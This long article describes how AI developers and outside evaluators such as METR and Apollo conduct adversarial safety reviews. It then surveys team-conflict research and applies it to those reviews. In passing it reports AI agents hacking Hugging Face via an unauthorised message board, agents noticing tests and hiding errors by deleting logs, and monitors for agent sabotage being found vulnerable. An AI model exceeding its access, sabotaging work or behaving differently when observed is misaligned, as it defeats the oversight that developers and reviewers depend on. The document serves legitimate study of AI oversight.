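# Structuring adversarial review of AI systems by internal safety teams and external auditors

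## What adversarial review of an AI system is and who takes part

In an adversarial review of an AI system, people whose job is to find faults examine the system or the case for its safety. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their own staff do some of this work and invite outsiders to do more. A reviewer may try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, or may spend weeks examining the written argument that it is safe without ever using the model. Either way, the reviewer looks for reasons to doubt a conclusion the company has reached or is about to reach, such as that a model is safe enough to release.

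"Adversarial review" is a looser term than "evaluation", "verification" or "audit". It can take the form of an audit, but it also includes a memo from a sceptical colleague. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a claim is true. It defines an "audit" as a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

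### The parties and what each wants

The developer is the company that builds the system and the staff responsible for it. It has commercial reasons to invite criticism. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside reviewers can catch a fault before it becomes a costly incident, reassure hesitant customers and government agencies, and leave a record that may help the company in court. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives another reason. Anthropic's staff want to account publicly for their decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the material would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider who has seen the material can publish conclusions about it instead.

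Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about leaked trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Legal exposure also gives developers reason to care what reviewers write down. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its latest outside assessors, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

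Developers also tend to describe review as a way to support claims about their systems. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists confirming safety claims and building confidence in them among the uses of third-party assessment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose as providing additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. A reviewer asked to confirm a claim may run the same tests as one asked to disprove it, but the reviewer confirming it can stop when the results look good.

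An internal reviewer is an employee or team that the developer assigns to criticise its safety work. Internal reviewers can see the most, because they know the systems and can ask the person who ran a test what went wrong the first time. But they depend on the developer for their pay, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Beth Barnes, by her own account in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. She quit in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because she felt she could press for safety more effectively from outside. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation, ostensibly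 for sharing information inappropriately.

An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the system or examines the developer's evidence and practices. External evaluators serve different audiences. METR's staff describe their aim as informing the public about the risks of advanced AI. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will work at OpenAI mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. An evaluator like METR wants access to the evidence and freedom to publish. It risks missing an important fault, or having the developer use its name to vouch for work it could not properly check. The second risk is why Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls it essential that it may explain in public the conditions and limits of its work.

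Executives and, above them, the board decide whether to release a model, delay it or restrict its use. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give them the full report even when the public gets a redacted one. They want a clear answer before the launch date, and they are responsible for speed and market position as well as safety. They can err by shipping a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one while a competitor ships. The losses from a delay are visible within weeks, whereas a danger that a reviewer describes may never materialise, so even a conscientious executive will feel the losses more sharply than the danger.

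### Four kinds of review

Reviews differ in what the reviewer receives and what the reviewer produces, and those differences limit what each can find.

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how large the risks from its models are, and a critique of it is a written judgement on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two critiques, one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials.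 A critique can change the document it addresses. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's next risk report, its staff published a review and then an updated version, written around changes they expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Because these reviewers start from the developer's own document, they can more easily find a flaw in its reasoning than notice a fact that the developer left out.

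In an independent assessment, the reviewer chooses the question, gathers evidence inside the company and writes a standalone report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the broadest example so far, examines whether AI agents working inside four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) might act against them. METR's staff tested internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and examined non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. They assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. Each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The reviewer in such an assessment is not bound by the developer's framing but still relies on the developer to produce the right records.

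Outsiders who test the model receive the system itself, often an early version, and produce measurements and examples of its behaviour. OpenAI has supported such testing before release since GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's capacity for deception, skill at cyberattacks and ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. Testers may also attack the safeguards around a model. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Tests yield the most concrete evidence of the four kinds, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure the results mean much outside the test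 settings.

An investigation after an incident starts from the harm and uses logs, transcripts and accounts from staff to reconstruct what happened and why. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had requested the analysis and confined it to the events of 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's own report covered the period before and after. Because there was too much to read, the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than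 that of human researchers. They acknowledged this limitation in their report, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites it against them. An investigation still has an advantage over any test because the behaviour actually occurred, so nobody can dismiss it as an artefact of an artificial setting.

Real engagements mix these kinds. For example, Apollo's staff at OpenAI will check each of four claims about OpenAI's models against training records and their own tests. One of the claims is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control.

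### Four kinds of conflict

All of these reviews deliberately put people in conflict. Researchers who study teams distinguish four kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work, such as evidence, methods and conclusions. Relationship conflict is personal friction, dislike or distrust. Process conflict is disagreement about how to organise the work, such as deadlines, duties and access. Status conflict is a struggle over rank or authority.

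One objection can take all four forms. Suppose a developer's safety team wants to know whether a coding agent would delete records of its own mistakes. The team gives the agent 200 tasks in which deleting a log would hide an error. The agent deletes nothing, and the team writes that the risk is low. A reviewer then reads the transcripts and notices that the agent remarked in 70 of them that the task looked like a test.

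The reviewer could say, "The agent suspected a test in 70 runs, so we can't learn much from its good behaviour there. That leaves 130 clean runs. An agent that deletes a log once in a hundred tasks would have more than a one-in-four chance of producing 130 clean runs, so I don't think we can write 'low' yet." This is task conflict, and the safety team can answer it by building more realistic tasks, running more of them, or arguing that the agent's remarks about being tested were idle.

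In a relationship conflict, the reviewer might instead say, "You always find what management hopes you'll find, and I've stopped trusting your reports." The same flaw in the test prompted this remark, but it is about the team, and no further experiment would settle it.

In a third version, the reviewer raises a process conflict, complaining, "You sent us 200 transcripts on Thursday evening for a decision on Friday morning, and nobody had agreed who would read them." The complaint may be fair, but the safety team could resolve it with a better schedule and still never hear about the 70 transcripts.

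Finally, someone might say, "It's for my group to say whether a test is good enough. Yours has no business signing off." This is status conflict because it is about who outranks whom. The objection may rest on a sound principle, since people judge their own work leniently, but the listener hears a claim to territory and will probably defend theirs.

People seldom keep the four separate. A reviewer who has lost an argument about access, for example, may word the next technical objection more sharply. The labels are useful mainly because the remedies differ. A better experiment can fix a bad test, which goodwill cannot, but it will not reduce distrust.

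### From informal pilots to evaluators inside the company

Outside review of this sort is only a few years old. In early 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later stated that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. Its staff explained that these were informal pilots covered by confidentiality agreements, that METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding on release. The testers also had limited access to GPT-4. They could not fine-tune it (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and never saw the final version. By October 2025 METR was publishing critiques of Anthropic's risk reports, and in early 2026 it ran its assessment across four companies. In October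 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of six weeks.

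Critics immediately complained about the arrangement at OpenAI, judging its November terms against the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Nearly all of this is process conflict, and it arose before the assessors had published any findings. The terms of access, which vary a good deal between developers and evaluators, also determine which task conflicts can take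 place, because an evaluator cannot object to a test whose results it has not seen.

In practice, external reviewers need a developer's cooperation to see its unreleased models, training records and logs of internal incidents, but they must also be willing to publish conclusions the developer will dislike. NPR describes the resulting balance of power as lopsided, and the companies still choose who reviews them. Anyone can test a model that is already public, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without company involvement. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure. But it does use model access and tokens (credit for running the models) that developers provide, and under a voluntary arrangement a developer unhappy with one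 report can decline to take part in the next.

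## Disagreement about the work and conflict between people: what the evidence shows

Researchers who study work teams have long disagreed about whether conflict can help a team. Early theorists mostly thought it created tension and distracted people from their work, though a few thought a little of it could be useful. In the 1990s Karen Jehn, an organisational researcher, suggested that the answer depends on what the conflict is about. Jehn (1995), in *A Multimethod Examination of the Benefits and Detriments of Intragroup Conflict*, studied 105 work groups and management teams. Within a few years, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict (disagreement about the work) mostly helps a team and relationship conflict (conflict between people) harms it. A developer that invites criticism of its safety work relies on much the same idea, since it hopes for arguments about evidence without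 personal hostility. Later research supports the claim about relationship conflict much better than the claim about task conflict.

### Why disagreement might help and hostility might hurt

Members of a team usually know different things. If they agree early, someone with an awkward fact has little reason to mention it, and the team may settle on the first plausible answer. Disagreement about the work gives that person a reason to speak and the others a reason to check what they believe. In the earlier coding agent example, the safety team already had the transcripts, but nobody pointed out the remarks about being tested until a sceptical reader did.

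Jehn expected task conflict to help mainly in non-routine work, where no standard solution exists. A team that follows a well-tested procedure gains little from debating it and may do the job worse. Judging whether a new model is safe is non-routine, so on Jehn's theory task conflict should improve it.

Relationship conflict should reduce information sharing. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026) attribute the harm to threat and anxiety, which leave people less able to take in information about the task. Hostility also makes them less willing to depend on one another. An engineer who dislikes a reviewer might answer only the question asked and not mention a log file that would have prompted a better one. Status conflict should reduce sharing too, because people competing for influence have a reason to withhold what they know. Theorists were less sure about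 process conflict, because a debate about who does what can improve the plan, but someone who gets an unwelcome job may take it as an insult.

Other researchers doubted that task conflict was so harmless. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, contrast Jehn's theory with the view that conflict of any kind uses up attention. On that view, a little disagreement makes people more alert, but as it grows more intense, they have less capacity left for the problem. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Carnevale and Probst, in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict. Among those who expected a hostile negotiation, flexible and creative thinking dropped substantially.

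### Three meta-analyses

At least four meta-analyses have pooled correlations between conflict and team performance from many studies. One, by O'Neill and colleagues in 2013, drew on a single database, and the other three searched more widely. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse. In a typical study, team members answer a questionnaire about how often they disagree over the work, or how much friction and anger there is in the group. Researchers compare the answers with a measure of each team's performance. The three broader meta-analyses all enlarged the correlations somewhat to make up for imprecise measurement.

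De Dreu and Weingart found 30 usable studies from 1994 to 2001. Later researchers cite their work for correlations with performance of −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. (The averages across all the studies were −0.20 and −0.25; the cited figures appear to leave out one outlier from each analysis.) Task conflict therefore looked about as harmful as relationship conflict. Conflict also had a stronger negative relation with performance in complex work than in routine production, the reverse of what Jehn's theory predicts for task conflict. Results varied sharply between studies, including Jehn's own. The correlation for task conflict was +0.44 in Jehn's *Enhancing Effectiveness* (1994), a study of 88 work groups, and −0.31 in the data from her 1995 study and a related one from 1999.

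*The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies covering 8,880 groups and got different results from De Dreu and Weingart's analysis nine years earlier. A version of the newer analysis in de Wit's doctoral thesis of the same title (2013) gives correlations with performance of −0.01 for task conflict, −0.16 for relationship conflict and −0.15 for process conflict. When de Wit and colleagues included only the studies that De Dreu and Weingart could have used, they found the same general pattern as the earlier analysis, so the difference came from the newer studies. Among other changes, the number of studies of decision-making teams had grown from 5 to 23.

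De Wit also reports that, when each type of conflict is considered with the others held constant, task conflict had a small positive relation with performance (0.15), while relationship and process conflict had negative ones. This fits Jehn's theory, but the margin of error for task conflict reached down to zero, and the underlying studies differed so much that de Wit advises caution. Even where performance did not suffer, task conflict was associated with lower trust within the group (a correlation of −0.45) and lower satisfaction among members (−0.24). People can hear a challenge to their opinion as a judgement on their competence, even when the critic carefully sticks to the evidence.

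The update by Yuan and colleagues is the largest of the three, with 268 separate samples of teams. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published it online in August 2025 and in print in 2026. The average correlation with performance was −0.09 for task conflict, −0.28 for relationship conflict, −0.33 for process conflict and −0.38 for status conflict. The first two figures each come from more than 200 samples, but the process conflict figure comes from 40 and the status conflict figure from only 15.

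Some of the apparent worsening since 2012 comes from a change in how the correlations were corrected for imprecise measurement. De Wit and colleagues corrected for how consistently each questionnaire measured conflict. Yuan and colleagues corrected for how reliably team members' combined answers captured the level of conflict in their team, which enlarges the correlations more. In their *Online Appendix*, they repeat the calculation with a correction like the older one and get −0.07, −0.23, −0.26 and −0.32. The average for task conflict still turns slightly negative, so newer studies must account for most of that change. For relationship and process conflict, the choice of correction accounts for roughly two fifths of the worsening.

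If conflict and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.09 means that about 47% of teams with above-average task conflict perform better than average, compared with 50% if there were no relation. The share is about 41% for relationship conflict and 38% for status conflict. The average effect of task conflict is so small that it would be hard to notice in any single organisation. On this evidence, managers have little reason to fear technical disagreement and no reason to expect that more of it will improve the work.

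### How much the relation varies between settings

An average of −0.09 could mean that task conflict is slightly harmful everywhere, or that it helps in some settings and hurts in others. Yuan and colleagues estimated how much the true correlation varies between settings, after allowing for chance variation from small samples. For task conflict, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 0.30, more than three times the size of the average.

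If the true correlations follow a bell curve centred on −0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.30, task conflict would go with better performance in about 38% of settings. Many of these positive correlations would be too weak to matter. Only about 17% of settings would have a correlation above +0.20, while about 36% would have one below −0.20.

For relationship conflict, the average is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.26. Zero is therefore 1.08 standard deviations above the average, and the positive share falls to about 14%. The table gives the same calculation for all four types of conflict, using the figures from Yuan and colleagues, next to the averages from the earlier work.

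| Type of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | De Wit and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Standard deviation between settings | Settings with a positive relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Relationship | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.26 | 14% |
| Process | not studied | −0.15 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 7% |
| Status | not studied | not studied | −0.38 | 0.17 | 1% |

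The 38% is a share of settings, each being the group of teams in one study, so it does not mean that 38% of teams benefit from disagreement. The calculation assumes a bell curve and treats every difference between studies as a difference between settings, although some of the variation comes from how researchers measured conflict and performance. The 1% for status conflict is the least reliable figure, because 15 samples are too few to estimate either the average or the spread precisely.

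Still, task and status conflict differ greatly. Whether task conflict goes with good or bad performance depends heavily on the circumstances, while there is little sign that status conflict helps under any circumstances.

### What makes task conflict look better or worse

In all three meta-analyses, the most consistent influence on how task conflict relates to performance is how closely task conflict and relationship conflict are correlated. The average correlation between the two is 0.54. Yuan and colleagues fitted a line to show how the result for task conflict changes with this correlation. Where it is only 0.2, the line gives a correlation between task conflict and performance of about −0.01. Where it is 0.8, the line gives −0.25. Disagreement about the work therefore has the most negative association with performance in studies where the teams that argue about the work also tend to be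 the teams whose members dislike each other.

This is good evidence that disagreement about the work and conflict between people are worth keeping apart, but it comes from comparing whole studies. De Wit warns that it does not show that a particular group will do badly when both kinds of conflict are high. Showing that would require comparing groups directly. The overlap between the two also leaves open whether the argument or the dislike comes first, which bears on trust and on whether people feel safe to speak.

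The correlation between task conflict and team performance also depends on how performance is measured. In the 99 samples where researchers measured overall effectiveness, roughly how well the team met its goals, the average correlation was −0.21. It was +0.05 for innovation and +0.12 for financial performance. It was highest, at +0.19, for the quality of the team's decisions, the outcome closest to the purpose of a safety review.

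That last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 8 samples, covering 528 teams. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages compatible with the data, runs from −0.29 to +0.67, so the true average could be clearly harmful or strongly beneficial. Results also vary between studies even more than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.54. De Wit and colleagues had also found a better result for decision quality than for overall performance, so the difference between the two outcomes may well be real. But Yuan and colleagues point out that task conflict had no statistically reliable positive relation with any outcome they examined.

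Larger teams fared worse, with the correlation falling by about 0.02 for each additional member, so it would be about 0.10 lower for teams of ten than for teams of five. This could be because an argument among ten people takes longer to settle, or because more of them have no stake in the disputed point.

The average correlation between task conflict and performance varied with the questionnaire used. Most studies use one that Jehn developed, on which people rate how often members of their group disagree about the work. In those 180 samples, the average correlation was −0.10. In another 14 samples, which used a newer questionnaire by Kristin Behfar and colleagues that concentrates on concrete behaviour such as debates and discussions, it was +0.17. On the newer questionnaire, task conflict also had almost no overlap with relationship conflict. Debating a point may help a team while a general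 sense of being at odds does not. Alternatively, people who get on well may describe their disagreements as "discussions", in which case the questionnaire partly measures goodwill. Without the correction for imprecise measurement, the difference between the two averages is smaller and could be due to chance.

The average correlation of −0.09 may overstate the harm for two further reasons. First, the correlation with task conflict was −0.24 when team members rated their own performance, but −0.06 when the measure of performance came from elsewhere. Someone who has had an unpleasant month will probably rate both the atmosphere and the results poorly. Second, the correlation was −0.13 when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time, but only −0.02 when they measured performance later. Arguments may damage the work, but teams also have more to argue about when their work is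 going badly, and researchers cannot separate these effects with a single survey.

These influences overlap, so Yuan and colleagues also tested them jointly in the 116 samples with enough information. The overlap with relationship conflict, the outcome measured and the use of self-ratings still made a difference, but team size, the questionnaire and the timing of the measurements no longer did. This weakens the case for those last three but does not rule them out, because the joint test included little more than half of the samples.

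The kind of work also seems to matter, though the findings have changed over time. De Dreu and Weingart found conflict most harmful in complex work, while de Wit and colleagues found no clear difference between types of work. In the newest data, task conflict was most harmful in routine production and service work, where the average was −0.30, compared with −0.07 in decision-making and −0.02 in projects. This is closer to Jehn's prediction, except that the averages for more complex work are near zero rather than positive.

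### Applying team research to AI review

This research wasn't designed to answer questions about safety reviews, and it fits them poorly in several respects. Nearly all the evidence is correlational. The studies that De Dreu and Weingart collected all measured conflict as it occurred, and Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which team members reported it themselves. To learn what disagreement causes, researchers have to create it, as they do in experiments on assigned critics. Almost half of the samples on task conflict (96 of 211) are also student teams, whose members can stop working together at the end of term.

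The outcomes measured are a bigger problem, because reviews exist to find faults and hardly any of these studies counted the faults found. A company might review 20 models in a year, with each review causing a week of argument and delaying the release, and one review uncovering a dangerous flaw. If a researcher asked the 20 teams how well they had met their goals, most would correctly report that the arguments had delayed them. The researcher would find a negative correlation between task conflict and effectiveness, even though the one discovery might justify the whole programme.

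The questionnaires also record how much people disagreed, whether or not their objections had merit. A reviewer who raises ten trivial objections creates more task conflict than one who raises a single decisive objection. A review with little disagreement may mean that the evidence was sound, that the reviewer missed something or that the reviewer gave in. Because the score doesn't show whether objections had merit or why there were few of them, a developer should not treat the amount of argument as a sign that its review is working.

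Finally, a reviewer and a developer are not a team in the sense of this research. De Wit and colleagues excluded studies of pairs and of buyers and sellers, and Yuan and colleagues warn against extending their results to pairs. Yet a review often consists of one person at an evaluator questioning one person at the company, under a contract between their employers. A reviewer and a developer can also finish without agreeing, whereas a product team that cannot agree has to keep arguing or stop work. Anthropic, for example, released its risk report together with METR's critique of it. Unresolved disagreement does less harm when the two sides do not have to produce a joint answer, and readers may learn more from it than from a compromise. An internal reviewer, who shares an employer and perhaps a manager with the people under review, is closer to the teams in these studies. Embedded evaluators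 fall between internal and external reviewers.

For these reasons, not all the practical advice from team research applies to adversarial review. Yuan and colleagues suggest that managers of large teams, and of teams doing production or service work, may want to put smooth cooperation ahead of encouraging different opinions. That may be sensible for a team assembling cars or answering calls, but an adversarial review that followed this advice would have no purpose. The best current estimate is that disagreement does not, on average, make groups perform better, so the case for adversarial review has to rest on the harm an undetected fault could do and on evidence that reviewers find faults.

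The finding about relationship conflict applies better to adversarial review. Yuan and colleagues found that relationship conflict was, on average, negatively related to every performance outcome they examined, though the relation with decision quality was close to zero and based on only 7 samples. The proposed explanation is that people who feel attacked share less information. This ought to matter at least as much in a review, because the developer's staff hold most of the information the reviewer needs. The harm may also grow over time. In 15 samples where researchers measured conflict repeatedly, the correlation between relationship conflict and performance became more negative by about 0.07 with each further measurement, while the correlation for task conflict showed no trend of this kind. A bad start could therefore do more harm when evaluators spend four months inside a company or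 return for every new model than when they visit once.

The large negative averages for process and status conflict are a good reason to settle deadlines, access and the right to decide before the review begins, so that people don't have to argue about them and the evidence at the same time. But while a quarrel over procedure within a team mostly wastes time, an outside evaluator who quarrels over access may be trying to get the only records that could show a safety claim to be wrong. If the evaluator gives in to avoid conflict, the engagement will go more smoothly, but the company's claim will go unchecked.

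## Keeping criticism from turning personal

A reviewer whose job is to find faults cannot avoid arguments about the work. Whether those arguments turn into personal dislike seems to depend on how much people trust each other, how well they think their work is going, and how they express and handle disagreement.

### How an objection becomes a quarrel

Suppose a developer's safety team has built a monitor, a program that reads what a coding agent does and raises an alarm if the agent seems to be sabotaging its task. The team stages 50 acts of sabotage. The monitor catches 49 of them, and the team reports a detection rate of 98%. A reviewer writes in the margin:

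> "This is a joke. You wrote 50 attacks your own monitor could catch, gave yourselves 98% and hoped nobody would look. Anyone competent would be ashamed of it."

The reviewer has noticed a real weakness in the test. But the engineer who wrote the attacks reads in his criticism that she is dishonest and incompetent, and she replies that he has never built a monitor and has no idea how hard it is. He takes this for evasion and starts searching her other work for mistakes. When he later asks for the results of the final test, she sends only those and doesn't mention an earlier run in which the monitor did worse. He stops showing her his drafts, so she can no longer correct his misreadings before her managers see them.

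A polite objection can start the same sequence. *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal* (Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues, 2016) explains that people identify almost at once with any position they take in an argument, so criticism of the position feels like criticism of them. They defend it more rigidly and dismiss the criticism, and the critic hits back. People are especially likely to suspect bad motives when opinions are hard to justify and the stakes are high, as they are in most safety reviews in the week before a release. The ill feeling also lingers, making people more suspicious of the next objection.

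Simons and Peterson (2000), in *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, considered three explanations for why task conflict and relationship conflict occur together. People may dislike a critic because they suspect a hidden motive, harsh tactics may cause the dislike directly, or people who already dislike each other may find fault with each other's work. In a survey of executive teams at 70 US hotel companies, the two kinds of conflict were less closely linked in teams whose members trusted one another. Simons and Peterson took this as support for the first explanation, because someone who trusts a critic has less reason to look for a hidden motive. They found only a weak effect of harsh tactics. A survey cannot show that the trust came first, though, since executives who have argued for years without falling out may trust each other for that reason.

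A 2007 experiment found a larger role for harsh tactics. In *Effects of Conflict Management Strategies on Perceptions of Intragroup Conflict*, DeChurch, Hamilton and Haas paired 270 psychology students to play the president and vice-president of a student organisation who disagreed about how to choose two members for a trip. The experimenters told each president either to compete to win, collaborate, compromise, give way or avoid the issue, but gave the vice-presidents no such instruction. After five minutes of discussion, the vice-presidents rated the personal friction from 1 to 5.

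Vice-presidents whose partners had competed rated friction at 3.21 on average, compared with 2.19 when partners had collaborated and between 2.56 and 2.88 for the other approaches. Across all the pairs, friction fell from 3.13 before the discussion to 2.73 after it, so talking usually helped, but apparently not when one side was trying to win. After the discussion, the vice-presidents also distinguished less between task conflict and relationship conflict. The correlation between their ratings of the two was 0.14 when they had only read about the disagreement and 0.60 five minutes later. Correcting for measurement error gives a similar increase, from about 0.22 to 0.73.

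One flaw in the experiment is that each of the five instructions was given to only one session, so any other difference between sessions could have contributed to the result. The instruction to avoid the issue also had no detectable effect on how people behaved. In addition, the presidents outranked their partners, whereas reviewers usually don't outrank the people whose work they review.

### Recent failure and the fear of speaking up

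In March, April and June 2010, Günter and colleagues surveyed 60 teams at a Dutch organisation that helps people with disabilities in their daily lives. They asked about task conflict, relationship conflict and how well the team was performing. Task conflict predicted the course of relationship conflict only when people's ratings of their team's performance were lower than usual for that team. The researchers had expected relationship conflict to grow wherever people disagreed a lot about the work, but they found no such general pattern.

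In teams where perceived performance and task conflict were both low, relationship conflict fell by about 0.13 points a month on a five-point scale. Where performance was low and task conflict was high, it rose by 0.05 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, and over three months it would add up to about half a point, roughly the typical difference between teams. The data therefore better fit the idea that continued argument stops a struggling team from repairing its relationships than the idea that argument ruins them. Only 35% of the staff gave usable answers in the first round and 22% in the last, and some teams had only one respondent. With three rounds, Günter and colleagues could not establish which kind of conflict caused the other.

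Their explanation is that people identify with a successful team and will put up with some hurt feelings for its sake. An outside evaluator has no such bond with the developer's staff, so the result probably applies best to internal reviewers, and to the developer's own engineers as they argue over how to respond to an outsider's findings.

Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. It differs from trust, which concerns what people believe about a colleague's motives. In *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams*, Bradley, Postlethwaite and colleagues (2012) studied 117 teams of five students who worked together for a semester. The students answered questions about conflict and safety halfway through, and the researchers measured performance by each team's final project. This design avoids distortions from self-rated performance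 and from measuring conflict and performance at the same time. The researchers also used an earlier exam to control for how well the students knew the subject.

In teams whose members felt safe to speak, more task conflict went with better projects. The researchers had also expected conflict to go with worse projects in teams that felt unsafe, but Fradera (2012) points out in *When does group conflict lead to better performance?* that this decline was not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that safe teams benefit from disagreement than that unsafe teams suffer from it. Fradera adds that a team can be cohesive and work well without its members feeling safe to speak. A manager with a friendly, productive safety team should therefore not assume that its members would report a flaw in a test the manager is proud of.

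Both sides of a review need this safety. The engineer in the example had an unfavourable earlier run to disclose, and whether she mentions it depends on what she thinks her manager will do as well as on how the reviewer treats her. A friendly evaluator cannot reassure someone who has read that OpenAI fired three researchers who had been close to an outside investigation.

### How people handle and express a disagreement

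*Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) pooled 45 studies of 3,218 teams to compare what teams disagree about with how they handle disagreement. The amounts of task and relationship conflict together accounted for 3% of the variance in performance between teams. Three ways of handling conflict (collaborating, competing and avoiding) accounted for a further 13%. When the researchers entered the ways of handling conflict into the model first, these accounted for 15%, and the amounts of conflict added only about 2%.

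Performance correlated positively with collaborating (0.31) and with openness, meaning frank discussion of opposing views (0.33). It correlated negatively with competing (−0.23) and avoiding (−0.17). Performance may be the cause rather than the effect, since it is easier to collaborate when the work is going well. The amount of conflict mattered much more for how members felt about the team than for performance. It added 19% there even after the researchers had allowed for how conflict was handled, so skilful handling does not make a team with a lot of conflict a pleasant place to work.

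Reviewers should be careful about which of these categories they imitate. To measure competing, researchers typically ask whether members are firm in pursuing their side of an issue, as good reviewers often are. For collaborating, they typically ask whether the team looks for a solution acceptable to everyone, but a safety rating that everyone finds acceptable may be wrong. Openness best matches what a review needs. One of the studies measured it by asking whether the group encouraged criticism that challenged the feasibility of its work. Openness alone accounted for a further 8% of the variance in performance.

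Conflict handling covers a whole episode, including who gives way. In *The Directness and Oppositional Intensity of Conflict Expression*, Weingart, Behfar and colleagues (2015) look more closely at how people express opposition, and separate directness from intensity. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, a direct objection leaves little doubt that there is a conflict or what it is about. Intensity shows in how entrenched the speakers seem and whether they try to undermine the other side. Weingart and colleagues argued that these qualities determine whether a conflict escalates or calms down, but their paper is theoretical and has no data.

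The first broad test came in *Conflict Expression Tendencies in Workgroups* (2026), by Yeonjeong Kim, Weingart and others. They developed a questionnaire that distinguishes four habits of expressing disagreement. The reviewer of the monitor would be debating if he told the engineer that her attacks looked too easy and asked why she had chosen them. He would be arguing if he told her so and refused to budge, disguising if he only hinted vaguely at his doubts, and subverting if he told other teams behind her back that she faked her numbers. In six studies, some in the laboratory and some in workplaces, people gained more information, felt better and trusted each other more where the habit was debating, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *How Workplace Conflict Expression Shapes Team Performance*. The other three habits had negative effects. If so, a reviewer who hints at a fault to spare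 someone's feelings may leave the fault unclear and still damage the relationship.

Gergana Todorova and colleagues collected data from 232 health-care employees and concluded that whether debating improves the mood depends much on whether people learn something from the disagreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Recipe for Healthy Conflict*. Colleagues in a mild exchange state their views, listen and rebut where they need to, but in an intense one they listen less and repeat themselves. Tsai and Bendersky, in *The Pursuit of Information Sharing*, report four studies in which people who expressed a difference of opinion as a debate seemed more open to dissent than people who expressed it as a disagreement. They suggest that this apparent openness encourages others to share what they know.

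### Wording, timing and answering objections

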